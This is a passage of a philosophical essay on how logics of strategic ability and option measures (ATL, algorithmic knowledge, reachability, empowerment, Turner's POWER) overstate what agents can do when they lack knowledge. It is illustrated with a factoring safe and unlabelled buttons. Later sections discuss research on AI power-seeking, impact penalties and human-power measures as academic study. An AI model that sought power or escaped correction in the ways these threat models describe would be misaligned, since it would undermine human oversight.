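| 1,024 bits | 900 years | 11 months |
| 2,048 bits (617 digits) | 1 trillion years | 1 billion years |

The times for 1,024 bits may be overestimates. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind have found a cheaper way to factor keys of that size.

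All these estimates assume that the robber uses publicly known methods. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't publish their methods or name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that RSA is one of those systems. But in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) thinks the public wording of the US government's advisory doesn't settle which systems are weaker. So someone may already have a much faster way to factor N. If so, that person could see the same door as our robber and open the safe, while the robber still couldn't.

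### Chess

In chess, both players see the whole position. Dima and Jamroga (2023) note in *Computationally Feasible Strategies* that we can model this by making each state indistinguishable only from itself. Every strategy is then uniform, and a player considers only the actual state possible. The four levels of ability therefore coincide, so if any rule for choosing moves would force a win, the player has a winning strategy *de re*.

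If a chess player is in a winning position, ATL counts her as able to beat Karpov, whether she is a grandmaster or learned the rules this morning. Requiring uniform strategies doesn't fix this, because uniformity only limits agents that lack information.

### Knowledge as something the agent can compute

Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, make knowledge depend on what an agent can compute. They divide its state into data, meaning the information it has, and an algorithm that it applies to the data. Given a statement φ, the algorithm returns "yes", "no" or "?". With X for algorithmic knowledge:

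X_i φ is true if and only if agent i's algorithm returns "yes" for φ and i's data.

"No" means the agent doesn't know φ, which is different from knowing that φ is false. "?" means the agent can't work out whether it knows φ. An algorithm is sound if its definite answers are always correct, so one that always returns "?" is sound but useless. An algorithm is complete if it always gives a definite answer.

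The agent must actually have the algorithm. Halpern and colleagues compare an algorithm that always answers "yes" with one that always answers "no". One of them is right for any given question, but running both doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which to trust. The robber with two digits to choose from has the same problem. According to *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, Moses had earlier required only that an algorithm of some class exist, such as one that runs in polynomial time. If the model contains just one factoring safe, "print p, then q" is such an algorithm.

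Halpern and colleagues apply their definition to encrypted messages that someone with the factors of a large number can easily read. An eavesdropper without the factors knows the contents in the standard sense, which is of no practical use to him, but doesn't know them algorithmically. The person with the factors knows that the eavesdropper has seen the encrypted message, and is mainly unsure which algorithm the eavesdropper has.

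We have to be careful when we apply this definition to options. Suppose the robber's algorithm tests any pair of numbers by multiplying them and comparing the result with N. For the statement "typing p, then q, opens the safe", it returns "yes". So this formula is true:

∃d X_r Opens(d)

It is true even if he has never thought of p and q, because the definition covers what he would answer if someone asked him about that pair. To open the safe, he has to produce the pair himself. If p has 1,024 bits, we can express this as 1,024 yes-or-no questions, one for whether each bit is a 1. If his algorithm answers them all correctly, he can write down p and divide N by it to get q. An algorithm that can only multiply would have to return "?" for almost all of them.

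Algorithmic knowledge avoids logical omniscience, but it has few general laws. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that an agent can know φ, and know that φ implies ψ, without knowing ψ. We can't predict what an agent knows until we specify its algorithm. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* recovers some structure by considering only agents that reason with a fixed set of deduction rules. If an efficient algorithm can apply the rules, the agent can feasibly compute what it knows.

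Adding general laws can also bring omniscience back. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses the idea that knowing how means having an algorithm that gives answers in a reasonable time. If we add the law that anyone who knows how to compute f(x) and g(x) efficiently also knows how to compute f(x) + g(x) efficiently, and we can apply it without limit, we end up with an agent that can efficiently compute anything. The law seems plausible because one extra addition takes hardly any time. Wang's composition axiom carries a similar risk, because it lets us join any number of easy plans into one that nobody could finish.

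Finally, the algorithm has to finish within one round, and the modeller chooses how long a round lasts. If a round is a day, a 30-year calculation takes almost 11,000 rounds, and the robber knows the factors only at the end.

### Strategies short enough to use

Jamroga, Malvone and Murano put the limit on the strategy instead. An ordinary ATL strategy may have a separate entry for each of billions of states, which no person could learn. They proposed natural strategies, the ordered lists of rules that Aruta and colleagues' system looks for. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2020), in *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols*, use a version in which:

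- each condition refers only to things the agent can observe;
- the agent can perform the action wherever the condition is true;
- the last condition, written ⊤, is always true, so the agent always has something to do.

The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. The complexity of a strategy s is the total length of its conditions:

compl(s) = Σ |φ|

where |φ| is the number of symbols in condition φ, leaving out brackets. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩^≤k γ means that agent a has a natural strategy of complexity at most k that guarantees γ.

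For example, suppose the code is 0 or 1 and the robber is carrying the banker's note. He can type only at the keypad, and walking to the keypad does nothing if he is already there. Each basic statement counts as one symbol.

| Condition | Action | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| At the keypad ∧ the note shows 0 | Type 0 | 3 |
| At the keypad | Type 1 | 1 |
| ⊤ | Walk to the keypad | 1 |

The total is 5, so ⟨⟨r⟩⟩^≤5 F open is true. No strategy of complexity 4 works, because the condition for each digit must ensure that he is at the keypad, and at least one must also mention the note. Without the note, no list of any length works.

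The measure depends on the vocabulary. If one symbol meant "at the keypad with a 0 on the note", the total would fall to 3.

For the factoring safe, suppose that typing p and q is a single action. The strategy "always type p and q" then has one rule, with the condition ⊤, and its complexity is 1, the lowest possible. Even if he has to type each digit separately, he needs only about 617 short rules, provided the keypad shows how many digits he has typed. Jamroga and colleagues describe complexity as the mental effort of coming up with a strategy, memorising it and carrying it out. But for this safe, their measure leaves out the effort of coming up with the strategy, which is the only hard part.

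The limit is more useful for chess, where a winning strategy may need too many rules for anyone to remember. But even a short strategy can be hard to find, as when a single surprising move gives checkmate.

### Limits on memory and resources

Other versions of ATL limit the agent's memory. Suppose again that the robber is trying 10,000 codes and the keypad looks the same after each wrong one. If he has only m memory states, he can try at most m codes, so to be sure of success he needs 10,000 states, or about 14 bits of memory.

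Limiting memory also makes abilities easier to check. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) finds that when memory is bounded, model checking is no more complex than for memoryless agents. But for groups with perfect recall and imperfect information, no algorithm can solve every model-checking problem.

Resource-bounded logics specify how much of a resource each action uses and can express whether a strategy stays within a given limit. They can represent a robber who has time for only 720 attempts before the guard returns. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025) combines such limits with natural strategies.

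These limits don't solve the problem of the factoring safe either. Typing 617 digits takes a few minutes and little memory, however long it took to find them. We could instead treat running a factoring program as a sensing action that uses a lot of resources. But the program would give the robber information only if the model included states in which N has different factors, and such states are mathematically impossible.

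### Can an agent use a strategy it could never find?

If someone hands the robber a slip of paper with p and q on it, he can open the safe in minutes. Even a limited executor, which needs every choice spelled out, could follow the slip. But under the standard definition, the robber already knew both numbers.

Dima and Jamroga come closer to measuring the difficulty of finding a strategy. They consider a family of models, such as factoring safes of every size. An agent has a *uniform* ability, in their sense, if a single program within a given complexity class wins in every model. An *adaptive* ability allows a different program for each model. They prove that the two are not equivalent.

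Their programs receive a complete description of the model, which for a safe would list the result of every possible entry. If we give the program only N, the distinction between adaptive and uniform ability fits the robber's problem. The adaptive ability is trivial, because for each safe there is a fast program with that safe's factors written into it. The uniform ability requires a fast method of factoring any such number.

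However, the definition requires only that a suitable program exist. In Dima and Jamroga's example, Alice and then Bob ask a coffee machine for sugar or skip their turn. The machine counts the requests, m, and computes the m-th Fibonacci number. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence is the sum of the two before it. Bob gets sugar if the result is odd. He can skip every turn until his last, compute the Fibonacci number for the requests so far, and make one more request only if that number is even. The obvious way to compute it takes exponential time. But a Fibonacci number is even exactly when its place in the sequence is divisible by 3, so Bob only has to check whether the count is divisible by 3.

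Bob presses the same button under both methods. Under the definition, he has a polynomial-time ability even if he has never noticed the pattern. We could require him to have a way of finding the quick method, but then we would have to ask how he would find that way. Halpern and colleagues avoid this regress by asking which algorithm he has now.

Dima and Jamroga's approach also makes abilities hard to check. They show that model checking is undecidable even for severely restricted inputs.

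### Where should the limit be?

Dima and Jamroga object that fixed limits are usually arbitrary. If a recipe of 10 symbols is simple enough for buying a coffee, why is one of 11 too complex? They prefer limits on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. But we can't tell from a growth rate whether a particular robber can open a particular safe. The best public factoring method takes more than polynomial time but was still fast enough to factor an 896-bit number, and a polynomial-time method could be too slow to factor a 2,048-bit one.

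A limit that fits today's methods can also go out of date quickly. The public record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until Lu's result, so a limit set at 850 bits would have been correct for more than six years but too low by the middle of September 2026.

I think the right limit on a strategy's complexity depends on who is relying on the answer. Jamroga and colleagues study vVote, a voting system used in a 2014 election in Victoria, Australia. It lets voters check their receipts against a public list, partly by comparing serial numbers symbol by symbol. People skip tedious checks, so a designer who relies on voters to make them should count only short strategies. But when the designer asks whether a coercer can interfere with the vote, it is safer to allow for long and complicated strategies.

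Similarly, a robber deciding whether to try the factoring safe should go by the methods, computers and time he has, but a bank choosing N should allow for methods it has never heard of. Anthropic and OpenAI are taking this kind of precaution by planning to move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

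## How far do option measures overstate an agent's choices?

Economists, political philosophers and AI researchers have tried to measure how many options or how much control an agent has. An economist may want to compare the freedom of choice that two societies offer, while an engineer may want a robot that doesn't get stuck. Most of their measures depend on what the agent's actions would do, and leave out whether the agent knows what those actions would do.

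A single example shows how this affects four of these measures. An agent faces eight unlabelled buttons, each of which brings about a different one of eight outcomes. The agent knows this but not which button brings about which outcome, and it considers every possible wiring equally likely. It can press one button, once.

All eight outcomes are reachable, because each has a button that would bring it about, but the agent doesn't know how to bring about any of them. Any given button leads to any given outcome in 5,040 of the 8! = 40,320 possible wirings, so the agent has a 1/8 chance of getting the outcome it wants, whichever button it presses.

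### Counting the options

The simplest measure is the number of options. Economists call the set of options from which a person can choose one an opportunity set. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms force us to rank these sets by size:

- Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom of choice.
- A set of two options offers more than a set with only one of them.
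- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank.

The first axiom implies that {a} and {b} tie. The third then implies that {a, c} and {b, c} tie, and repeating such steps shows that any two sets of the same size tie. The second and third axioms together imply that a larger set ranks above a smaller one.

The axioms apply to a set of options that someone has already drawn up. Carter (2021), in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, says that economists who write about freedom of choice mostly start from a menu of options without asking what it is to open or close one. Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005), in *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, say that most models of freedom of choice assume the chooser has complete information about every alternative. Their examples of unknown options are things like an untried brand in a supermarket, whereas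 the agent at the buttons may know everything about the eight outcomes except how to get them.

The agent can press any of eight buttons, each with a different outcome, but does not know how to bring about any particular outcome. There are eight options whether we count button presses or reachable outcomes, so it is easy to mistake a choice among buttons for a choice among outcomes.

The same problem comes up in measuring political freedom. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter holds that redescribing an action doesn't create a new freedom. Garnett's *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty* (2007) objects using the case of a prisoner whose cell has a combination lock. Nobody stops him from entering 7-3-5-1-9-2-8, which happens to be the right combination. Entering those numbers is the same action as opening the lock, so Carter has to accept one of two unappealing conclusions,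 either that the prisoner is free to open the lock or that he isn't free to enter those numbers.

Carter brings in knowledge at one point, by assessing freedom by the foreseeable consequences of actions. Otherwise, a single action could count as indefinitely many freedoms, since its effects go on indefinitely. Garnett calls the foreseeability condition ad hoc, because ignorance doesn't generally reduce freedom on Carter's account.

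However, Carter measures what other people leave us free to do, and Garnett acknowledges that most theorists of this kind count ignorance as reducing freedom when other people are responsible for it. This may give Carter an answer about the prisoner, whose captors kept the combination secret. It also means that how much freedom the eight buttons offer depends on how they lost their labels. The agent is less free than before if a captor peeled the labels off, but just as free if they faded, even though it is equally unable to choose an outcome in both cases.

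### Reachability

Researchers who want to stop robots from doing irreversible damage have used a measure of what the robot can still reach. The computer scientist Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compare the states a robot could reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing, and penalise the robot for any loss. In the simplest version, the reachability of state y from state x is

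R(x, y) = max_π P(π reaches y from x)

where π ranges over policies and P is the probability of success. Another version gives less weight to states that take longer to reach.

The formula uses the best policy for each target in the environment as it actually is. For any of the eight outcomes, that policy is to press whichever button leads to it, so R = 1. But an agent that doesn't know the wiring can follow only a uniform strategy, so it has to press the same button under every wiring. Its best chance of reaching any particular outcome is 1/8. Total reachability over the eight outcomes is therefore 8 for an agent that knows the wiring and 1 for an agent that doesn't, the same as for an agent with only one button.

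### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is meant to put a number on this kind of preparedness. It is the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions A can transmit to its later observations S:

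E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation before we know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions.

Suppose that we hold the wiring fixed and that the agent can tell the outcomes apart. The button then determines the outcome, so H(S | A) = 0. H(S) is greatest when the agent presses each button with probability 1/8, which makes all the outcomes equally likely:

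E = 8 × (1/8) × log₂ 8 = 3 bits

If we average over the wirings the agent considers possible, each button leads to each outcome with probability 1/8, so knowing the button doesn't help us predict the outcome. H(S) and H(S | A) are then equal however the agent chooses, so E = 0.

Salge and colleagues distinguish these two calculations, and note that empowerment can vanish when we don't separate states in which actions have different effects. They mostly treat the state of the world as given, which produces the figure of 3 bits here. The standard algorithm in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) starts from known probabilities for what each action will do, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes an empowerment-maximising agent as having complete knowledge of how its environment works. The figure of 3 bits is correct for such an agent, and is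 an overstatement only when applied to an agent that doesn't know the wiring.

Empowerment depends on what an agent can observe after it acts, but not on what it knows beforehand. If all eight outcomes looked the same to the agent, its empowerment would be 0 even if it knew the wiring.

An agent can transmit 3 bits without being able to choose an outcome. An onlooker who knows the wiring can work out from the outcome which of the eight buttons the agent pressed, even if the agent had no idea what that button would do. Empowerment measures how well such an onlooker can infer the action from the outcome, but to choose an outcome, the agent has to find the action that leads to it.

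Measuring empowerment in bits can add to the confusion. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures a person's empowerment in bits per period to make it comparable with log₂ N, the uncertainty about which of N goals the person has. With eight goals, one for each outcome, both figures are 3 bits, which can wrongly suggest that the agent could achieve whichever goal it had. The paper treats the maximisation as a way of scoring a state, not as a prediction of what the person will do. It also points out that capacity describes what is possible over many uses of a channel, whereas the agent at the buttons has only one.

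### Average optimal value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It represents a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. V*_R(s) is the total reward the best policy would collect from state s onwards, with the reward t steps later multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Averaging V*_R(s) over many reward functions gives the state's average optimal value.

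This average includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues correct for both problems and call the result POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Suppose that an outcome, once the agent has brought it about, lasts for ever, and that we draw the reward for each state independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Let M be the reward for the best of the eight outcomes. An agent that knows the wiring gets M at every step after its press, which adds up to γM/(1 − γ). The factor in front cancels this to M, so its POWER is the average value of M. The probability that M is at most x is x⁸, because all eight rewards have to be at most x. Therefore

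average of M = ∫₀¹ (1 − x⁸) dx = 1 − 1/9 = 8/9.

An agent that doesn't know the wiring gets each outcome with probability 1/8, whichever button it presses. Its expected reward is the mean of the eight rewards, which is 1/2 on average. Turner and colleagues calculate the same POWER for a state the agent can never leave, so on average eight unlabelled buttons are no better for the agent than having no choice.

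Without the correction, both figures depend heavily on γ. At γ = 0.9, average optimal value is 8.5 for an agent that knows the wiring, and the matching figure is 5 for an agent that doesn't.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that the paper deals with optimal policies and agents that observe everything, and that by itself it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of the risks from real AI systems. Turner also described preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. This work defines a player's power as how well she could do with the best reply to her opponent's actual strategy. Two weak chess players can each have a reply that is certain to win, so if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, their powers add up to 2, although only one of them can win a game. The powers add up to the payoff available in the game only if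 both players are already playing their best replies. The excess comes from wins that neither weak player knows how to get.

### More buttons and worse choices

How much the measures overstate an agent's choices depends on the number of buttons:

| Buttons | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment with the wiring fixed | POWER | Average reward without knowing the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
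| 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The last two columns never differ by more than 1/2, because an outcome picked at random is often fairly good. But Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on which reward functions we average over. Suppose instead that one outcome, equally likely to be any of them, is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. With 1,024 buttons, an agent that knows the wiring always gets 1, while an agent that doesn't gets about 0.001 on average. Most of the robber's problems are of this kind, because only the open safe is useful to him.

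The overstatement can make option measures rank situations in the wrong order. Suppose an agent can enter a room with two labelled buttons or a room with eight unlabelled ones. The second room has more reachable outcomes (8 instead of 2), more empowerment (3 bits instead of 1) and more POWER (0.89 instead of 0.67). An agent that used any of these measures to decide where to go would pick the second room, but without knowing the wiring it can expect a reward of only 0.50 there, compared with 0.67 in the first.

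The measures also miss some ways of helping and harming people. If someone labels the eight buttons, the agent's average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.89, but its reachable outcomes, its empowerment with the wiring fixed and its POWER stay the same. Peeling the labels off again doesn't change these measures either.

### When trying again closes the gap

Now suppose the agent can press as many buttons as it likes, each press undoes the one before, and the agent sees the result each time. It can then press the buttons in turn until it gets the outcome it wants, which takes at most eight presses and 4.5 on average. The agent therefore knows how to bring about every reachable outcome.

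Whether empowerment reflects this depends on the kind of plan we allow. According to Salge and colleagues, most calculations include only action sequences fixed in advance. A fixed sequence of eight presses ends with whatever the last button brings about, and the agent doesn't know what that is. So if we average over the wirings, the agent's empowerment over the final outcome is still 0. If the agent can respond to what it sees, it has eight plans of the form "press new buttons until this outcome appears, then stop". Each is certain to end in a different outcome, so the agent's choice of plan transmits log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Salge and colleagues expect that allowing such responses will make little difference in most scenarios. Here it raises empowerment from 0 to 3 bits, because the agent can use its early presses to learn the wiring.

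The gap doesn't close completely if time matters. If an outcome loses a tenth of its value with each extra press, an agent that has to search gets about 71% as much value, on average, as one that knows where to press. The gap is larger if even one outcome is irreversible. If one of the eight outcomes destroys the buttons, an agent searching for one of the other seven has a 1/2 chance of finding it before it destroys them.

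### A captive facing soldiers

In a 2020 talk, published under the name TurnTrout, Turner described a more extreme case, in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Turner thinks there is probably some strange series of movements that would incapacitate them all if they saw it, because human brains are not secure systems. The best policy for almost any goal would start with these movements and then pursue the goal. Your average optimal value is therefore still quite high, although most people would say you had almost no power.

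Suppose you can make any of ten movements at each of twenty steps, and exactly one of the 10²⁰ possible series lets you go on to choose any of eight outcomes. If you make any other series, you die. If we count death as a ninth outcome, draw rewards as before and ignore the time the movements take, your POWER is 9/10, the same as that of a free person with the same nine outcomes. But if you don't know the right series, you are practically certain to die, and your expected reward is 1/2.

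The claim about soldiers' brains is speculative, but the problem doesn't depend on it. A captive with one attempt at a 20-digit code for a trapdoor would face the same problem, although that captive knows to look for a code, while someone facing soldiers may never suspect that the right movements exist.

After the talk, Rob Miles asked how power could ever change on this view. If you are locked in a box and some plan would get you out, you already seem to have the power that getting out would bring. Turner replied that if you think getting out is too hard and someone then releases you, you would see your power increase only at that point. Average optimal value changes much less when you are released, because the best policy would have got you out anyway. Turner would prefer to measure how well a particular way of thinking, such as a human's, would achieve a range of goals.

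### Why leave knowledge out?

A measure that leaves out an agent's ignorance sets an upper limit on what it could do if it learned more. Let R(a, w) be the reward for pressing button a when the wiring is w. Then, averaging over wirings:

max_a average_w R(a, w) ≤ average_w max_a R(a, w)

On the left, the agent has to pick one button for all the wirings, while on the right it can pick a different button for each. The best button for each wiring does at least as well under that wiring as any fixed choice, so the average on the right can't be lower. As in the robber's case, the two sides differ in the order of "there is a button" and "for every wiring".

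The result is similar for empowerment. Salge and colleagues report a proof that an agent's empowerment is never higher with no information about its situation than with partial information, and never higher with partial information than with full information. For example, if four of the buttons are red and the agent knows only that these lead to the first four outcomes, it can choose which half of the list the outcome comes from. Its empowerment is then 1 bit, compared with 0 bits for an agent that knows nothing about the wiring and 3 bits for one that knows all of it.

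An upper limit is useful for estimating what an adversary might do. If one of the eight buttons opens a prison door, the jailer should treat the open door as reachable, since the prisoner might guess right or learn the wiring from someone else. Predicting what an adversary will work out is often hard. In the discussion after Turner's talk, Ben Pace said he didn't know how to define which solutions a human can find, or how to measure when a plan comes within an AI's reach.

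But the limit covers only the actions and effects that someone has put in the model, so it would miss a hidden lever. It can also be too high to be useful. If Turner is right about the soldiers, every prisoner in view of a guard could in principle disable that guard, so the measure doesn't help the jailer decide which prisoners to worry about.

Leaving out knowledge also makes sense when we want to measure what an agent has permanently lost. Suppose someone destroys one of the eight buttons. An agent that doesn't know the wiring can still expect a reward of 1/2, so a measure based on its present knowledge shows no loss. POWER falls from 8/9 to 7/8, because there is now one fewer outcome that the agent could ever learn to choose.

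This is why such measures suit research on irreversible side effects. On AXRP, Turner described a method that penalises a robot for changing its ability to achieve randomly chosen goals, compared with doing nothing. In one experiment, the robot could shove a box into a corner for good or take a slightly longer route around it. The penalty gives the robot a reason to go around, even if it hasn't been told that the box matters. Turner argued that if people can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how bad the result can be, judged by people's true goal. The robot doesn't need to know that goal yet, as long as it can learn it later.

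Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner, objected that a broken vase is usually bad because its owner, rather than the robot, can no longer use it. Turner agreed that the robot's abilities are partly a convenient substitute for the human's, which are hard to specify in full. The substitute fails when the robot and the human know different things. If a robot kept all eight buttons working but scrambled their labels and remembered the wiring, it would lose no abilities, but its owner could no longer choose any of the outcomes.

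## Can an option measure take account of what the agent knows?

Researchers have proposed several measures that give an agent less credit for outcomes it doesn't know how to bring about. We can test them on the eight buttons, each of which leads to a different outcome. As before, the agent can press one button, once. Suppose that n of the buttons have correct labels, and that the agent treats all wirings that fit the labels as equally likely. Seven labels reveal the whole wiring, because only one outcome is left for the eighth button.

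### Counting only known options

The simplest repair is to count an outcome only if the agent has the *de re* ability to reach it:

N = the number of outcomes g for which ∃s ∀q′ Wins_g(s, q′)

Here s ranges over uniform strategies, and q′ over the situations the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. N is 0 with no labels, 1 with one label and 8 with seven labels.

This count ignores partial knowledge. If the agent knows only that the four red buttons lead to the first four outcomes, N is still 0. We can fix this by also counting goals such as "one of the first four outcomes". Eight outcomes form 255 non-empty sets. An agent that knows the wiring can guarantee an outcome from every one of them, an agent that knows only which four outcomes each colour leads to can do so for 31, and an agent that knows nothing can do so only for the set of all eight.

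The count can also jump when the agent gets one more press. Suppose each press undoes the one before and the agent can see the results. With seven presses, N is 0, even though the agent has a 7/8 chance of getting any outcome it wants. With eight presses, N is 8.

### Information that arrives before the choice

Economists have a smoother way of valuing a menu of options. In 1979 David Kreps modelled people who keep their options open because they don't yet know what they will want. The value of a menu is the value of the best choice in each possible future state, averaged over those states. Dillenberger and colleagues later applied a similar idea to information. A person picks a menu, receives a signal σ, and then makes the best choice in the light of it:

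M = Σ_σ P(σ) × max_a E[u(a) | σ]

E[u(a) | σ] is the expected utility of action a given the signal. Suppose the agent wants one particular outcome, worth 1, and the others are worth 0. With probability n/8, a label shows the wanted outcome and the agent is certain to get it. Otherwise the agent picks one of the unlabelled buttons, which adds 1/8 to its overall chance of success. So M = (n + 1)/8, and each label adds 1/8 to M.

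If we instead draw the rewards at random between 0 and 1, knowing what the colours mean raises the agent's average reward from 0.50 to 0.58, and knowing the whole wiring raises it to 0.89.

An observer can use this approach without seeing the signals. An agent that expects to learn nothing has no reason to prefer eight unlabelled buttons to one. If the agent would pay to keep all eight, we can infer that it expects to learn something about the wiring before it has to press one. Dillenberger and colleagues show how to use people's preferences between menus to work out what information they expect to receive.

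### Empowerment from the agent's own information

Salge and colleagues define a context-dependent empowerment. A context k is whatever the agent can tell about its situation from its senses and memory:

E(K) = Σ_k p(k) × max I(A; S | k)

We calculate the probability of each outcome using only what the agent knows in context k, then find the most information its actions could transmit. With n labels, each labelled button has its own effect, while the unlabelled buttons all have the same outcome probabilities and so count as one action. The result is log₂(n + 1) bits, which rises from 0 with no labels to 3 with seven.

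Salge and colleagues also look for the simplest context that gives an agent as much empowerment as knowing everything. In the button example, this context would include the wiring but not the colour of the walls. Specifying one of the 40,320 wirings takes about 15.3 bits, but 3 bits are enough to tell the agent which button leads to the outcome it wants.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, calculate how empowerment changes when an agent gets information. The agent starts in a T-shaped maze. One arm, chosen at random, has cheese at the end, and the other has an electric shock. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm it cannot leave, so it keeps observing the same thing.

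| Situation | Distinct effects the agent can choose between | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2: visit the cue, or enter an arm | 1 bit |
| After visiting the cue | 3: get cheese, get a shock, or see the cue again | log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits |
| In an arm | 1 | 0 bits |

At the start, left and right count as one action because each has a 50% chance of leading to the cheese. The visit doesn't move anything in the maze, so if we had fixed the position of the cheese instead of averaging over it, empowerment would have been log₂ 3 both before and after.

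The result also depends on which observations we include. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its position. Left and right then lead to different observations even before the visit, so empowerment is already at its maximum. If the agent at the buttons observes which button it has pressed, its empowerment is 3 bits even without labels. Wilson and colleagues suggest including only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about.

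They also distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs. An agent that is certain of the wrong wiring has 3 bits of subjective empowerment, though it may never get what it wants. Ideally, they would measure what an agent can actually do, but they have no working definition of this.

### Availability by degree

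Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, rejects the assumption that an option is either available or not. Each option x has a grade μ(x) from 0 to 1, which is the agent's chance of succeeding if it intends to do x. The simplest measure of freedom is the sum of the grades:

F = Σ_x μ(x)

Cote's main concern is weakness of will. Someone who usually gives in when friends suggest a drink has less access to an evening of work than someone who can resist. But the grades also cover ignorance. In Garnett's case of a room locked with a combination padlock, leaving is an option with a very low grade, and the grade rises as the prisoner rules out combinations.

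With n labels, each labelled outcome has grade 1. The other 8 − n outcomes each have grade 1/(8 − n), so their grades add up to 1 and F = n + 1. Carter's measure of freedom also uses probabilities, but of other people preventing an action, whether or not the agent intends it. Nobody is blocking the buttons, so on that measure the agent has eight options even without labels.

Cote objects to Carter with the case of a mind-reading enemy who blocks whatever you intend to do. The enemy rarely needs to block any given action, because you rarely intend it. You therefore have a good deal of freedom on Carter's measure, although nearly everything you attempt fails.

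Cote rejects the objection that an agent without a guarantee of success is free only to *try*. No course of action is literally certain to succeed, Cote argues, so the objection would imply that nobody is free to do anything except try. It would also imply that we are all equally free, since anyone can try to fly to a moon of Jupiter by flapping their arms. The same argument counts against N if we take N's guarantee literally.

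We still have to decide what to list as options before grading them. If we list button presses instead of outcomes, each has grade 1, and F is 8 even without labels. Adding the grades also lets many small chances count as much as one certainty, so by this measure 1,024 unlabelled buttons offer as much freedom as a single labelled one.

### The agent's own way of pursuing goals

In the talk about the soldiers, published as TurnTrout, Turner proposed replacing the perfect decision-maker with the agent's own way of thinking. Let A be an algorithm that takes a history of observations h and a goal R and produces a policy. We can write the proposal as:

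Power_A(h) = the average over R of V_R(h, A(h, R))

V_R(h, A(h, R)) is the reward that this policy would collect. When rewards are random, an algorithm that uses its information well gets 1/2 on average with no labels and 8/9 with seven labels, the same as under M.

The difference appears when the agent can't work something out. Suppose the labels are correct, but reading them requires factoring a 617-digit number. On the standard definition of knowledge, the agent knows the wiring, so N is 8 and the agent's context-dependent empowerment is 3 bits. But an algorithm that can't factor the number still has to press at random, so its average reward is 1/2.

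Someone has to specify the algorithm. Turner suggested limiting how much history it receives or how long it can search, but had no fully satisfactory answer. Daniel Filan pointed out that a trained system, such as a program that plays Atari games, may have no obvious place to insert a different goal. Turner replied that dividing an agent into an algorithm and a goal was, for now, a conceptual tool.

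Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure how agents actually behave. Their "effective empowerment" is the information that an agent's actual choices carry about its later states, averaged over the states it visits:

E(π) = the average over s of I(A; S* | s)

S* is the state a random number of steps later. The measure doesn't require a list of goals, and the researchers can estimate it from records of what the agent did. As text versions of two puzzles became harder, the measure fell further below its theoretical maximum, and the agents' average reward also fell.

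That makes effective empowerment a useful sign of ability in agents pursuing goals, but it doesn't show whether an agent knows what its actions will do. If an ignorant agent presses one of the eight buttons at random, its effective empowerment is 3 bits, because the state s includes the wiring. An agent that knows the wiring and always wants the same outcome always presses the same button, so its effective empowerment is 0 bits.

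### Heitzig and Potham's measure

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, combine probabilities with a model of how people behave. They want an AI system, which they call a robot, to increase people's power to achieve goals without guessing which goals those people have.

The calculation starts with the model of behaviour. In state s, a person with goal g chooses action a with probability

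π(a | s, g) = ν × π⁰(a | s, g) + (1 − ν) × e^(βQ(a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(b))

Q(a) is how well the person expects action a to serve the goal, π⁰ represents habits, and ν is how often habits take over. β sets how reliably the person picks the action that looks best. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking that action. In the model, people expect the robot to do the worst thing its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham assume this to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic.

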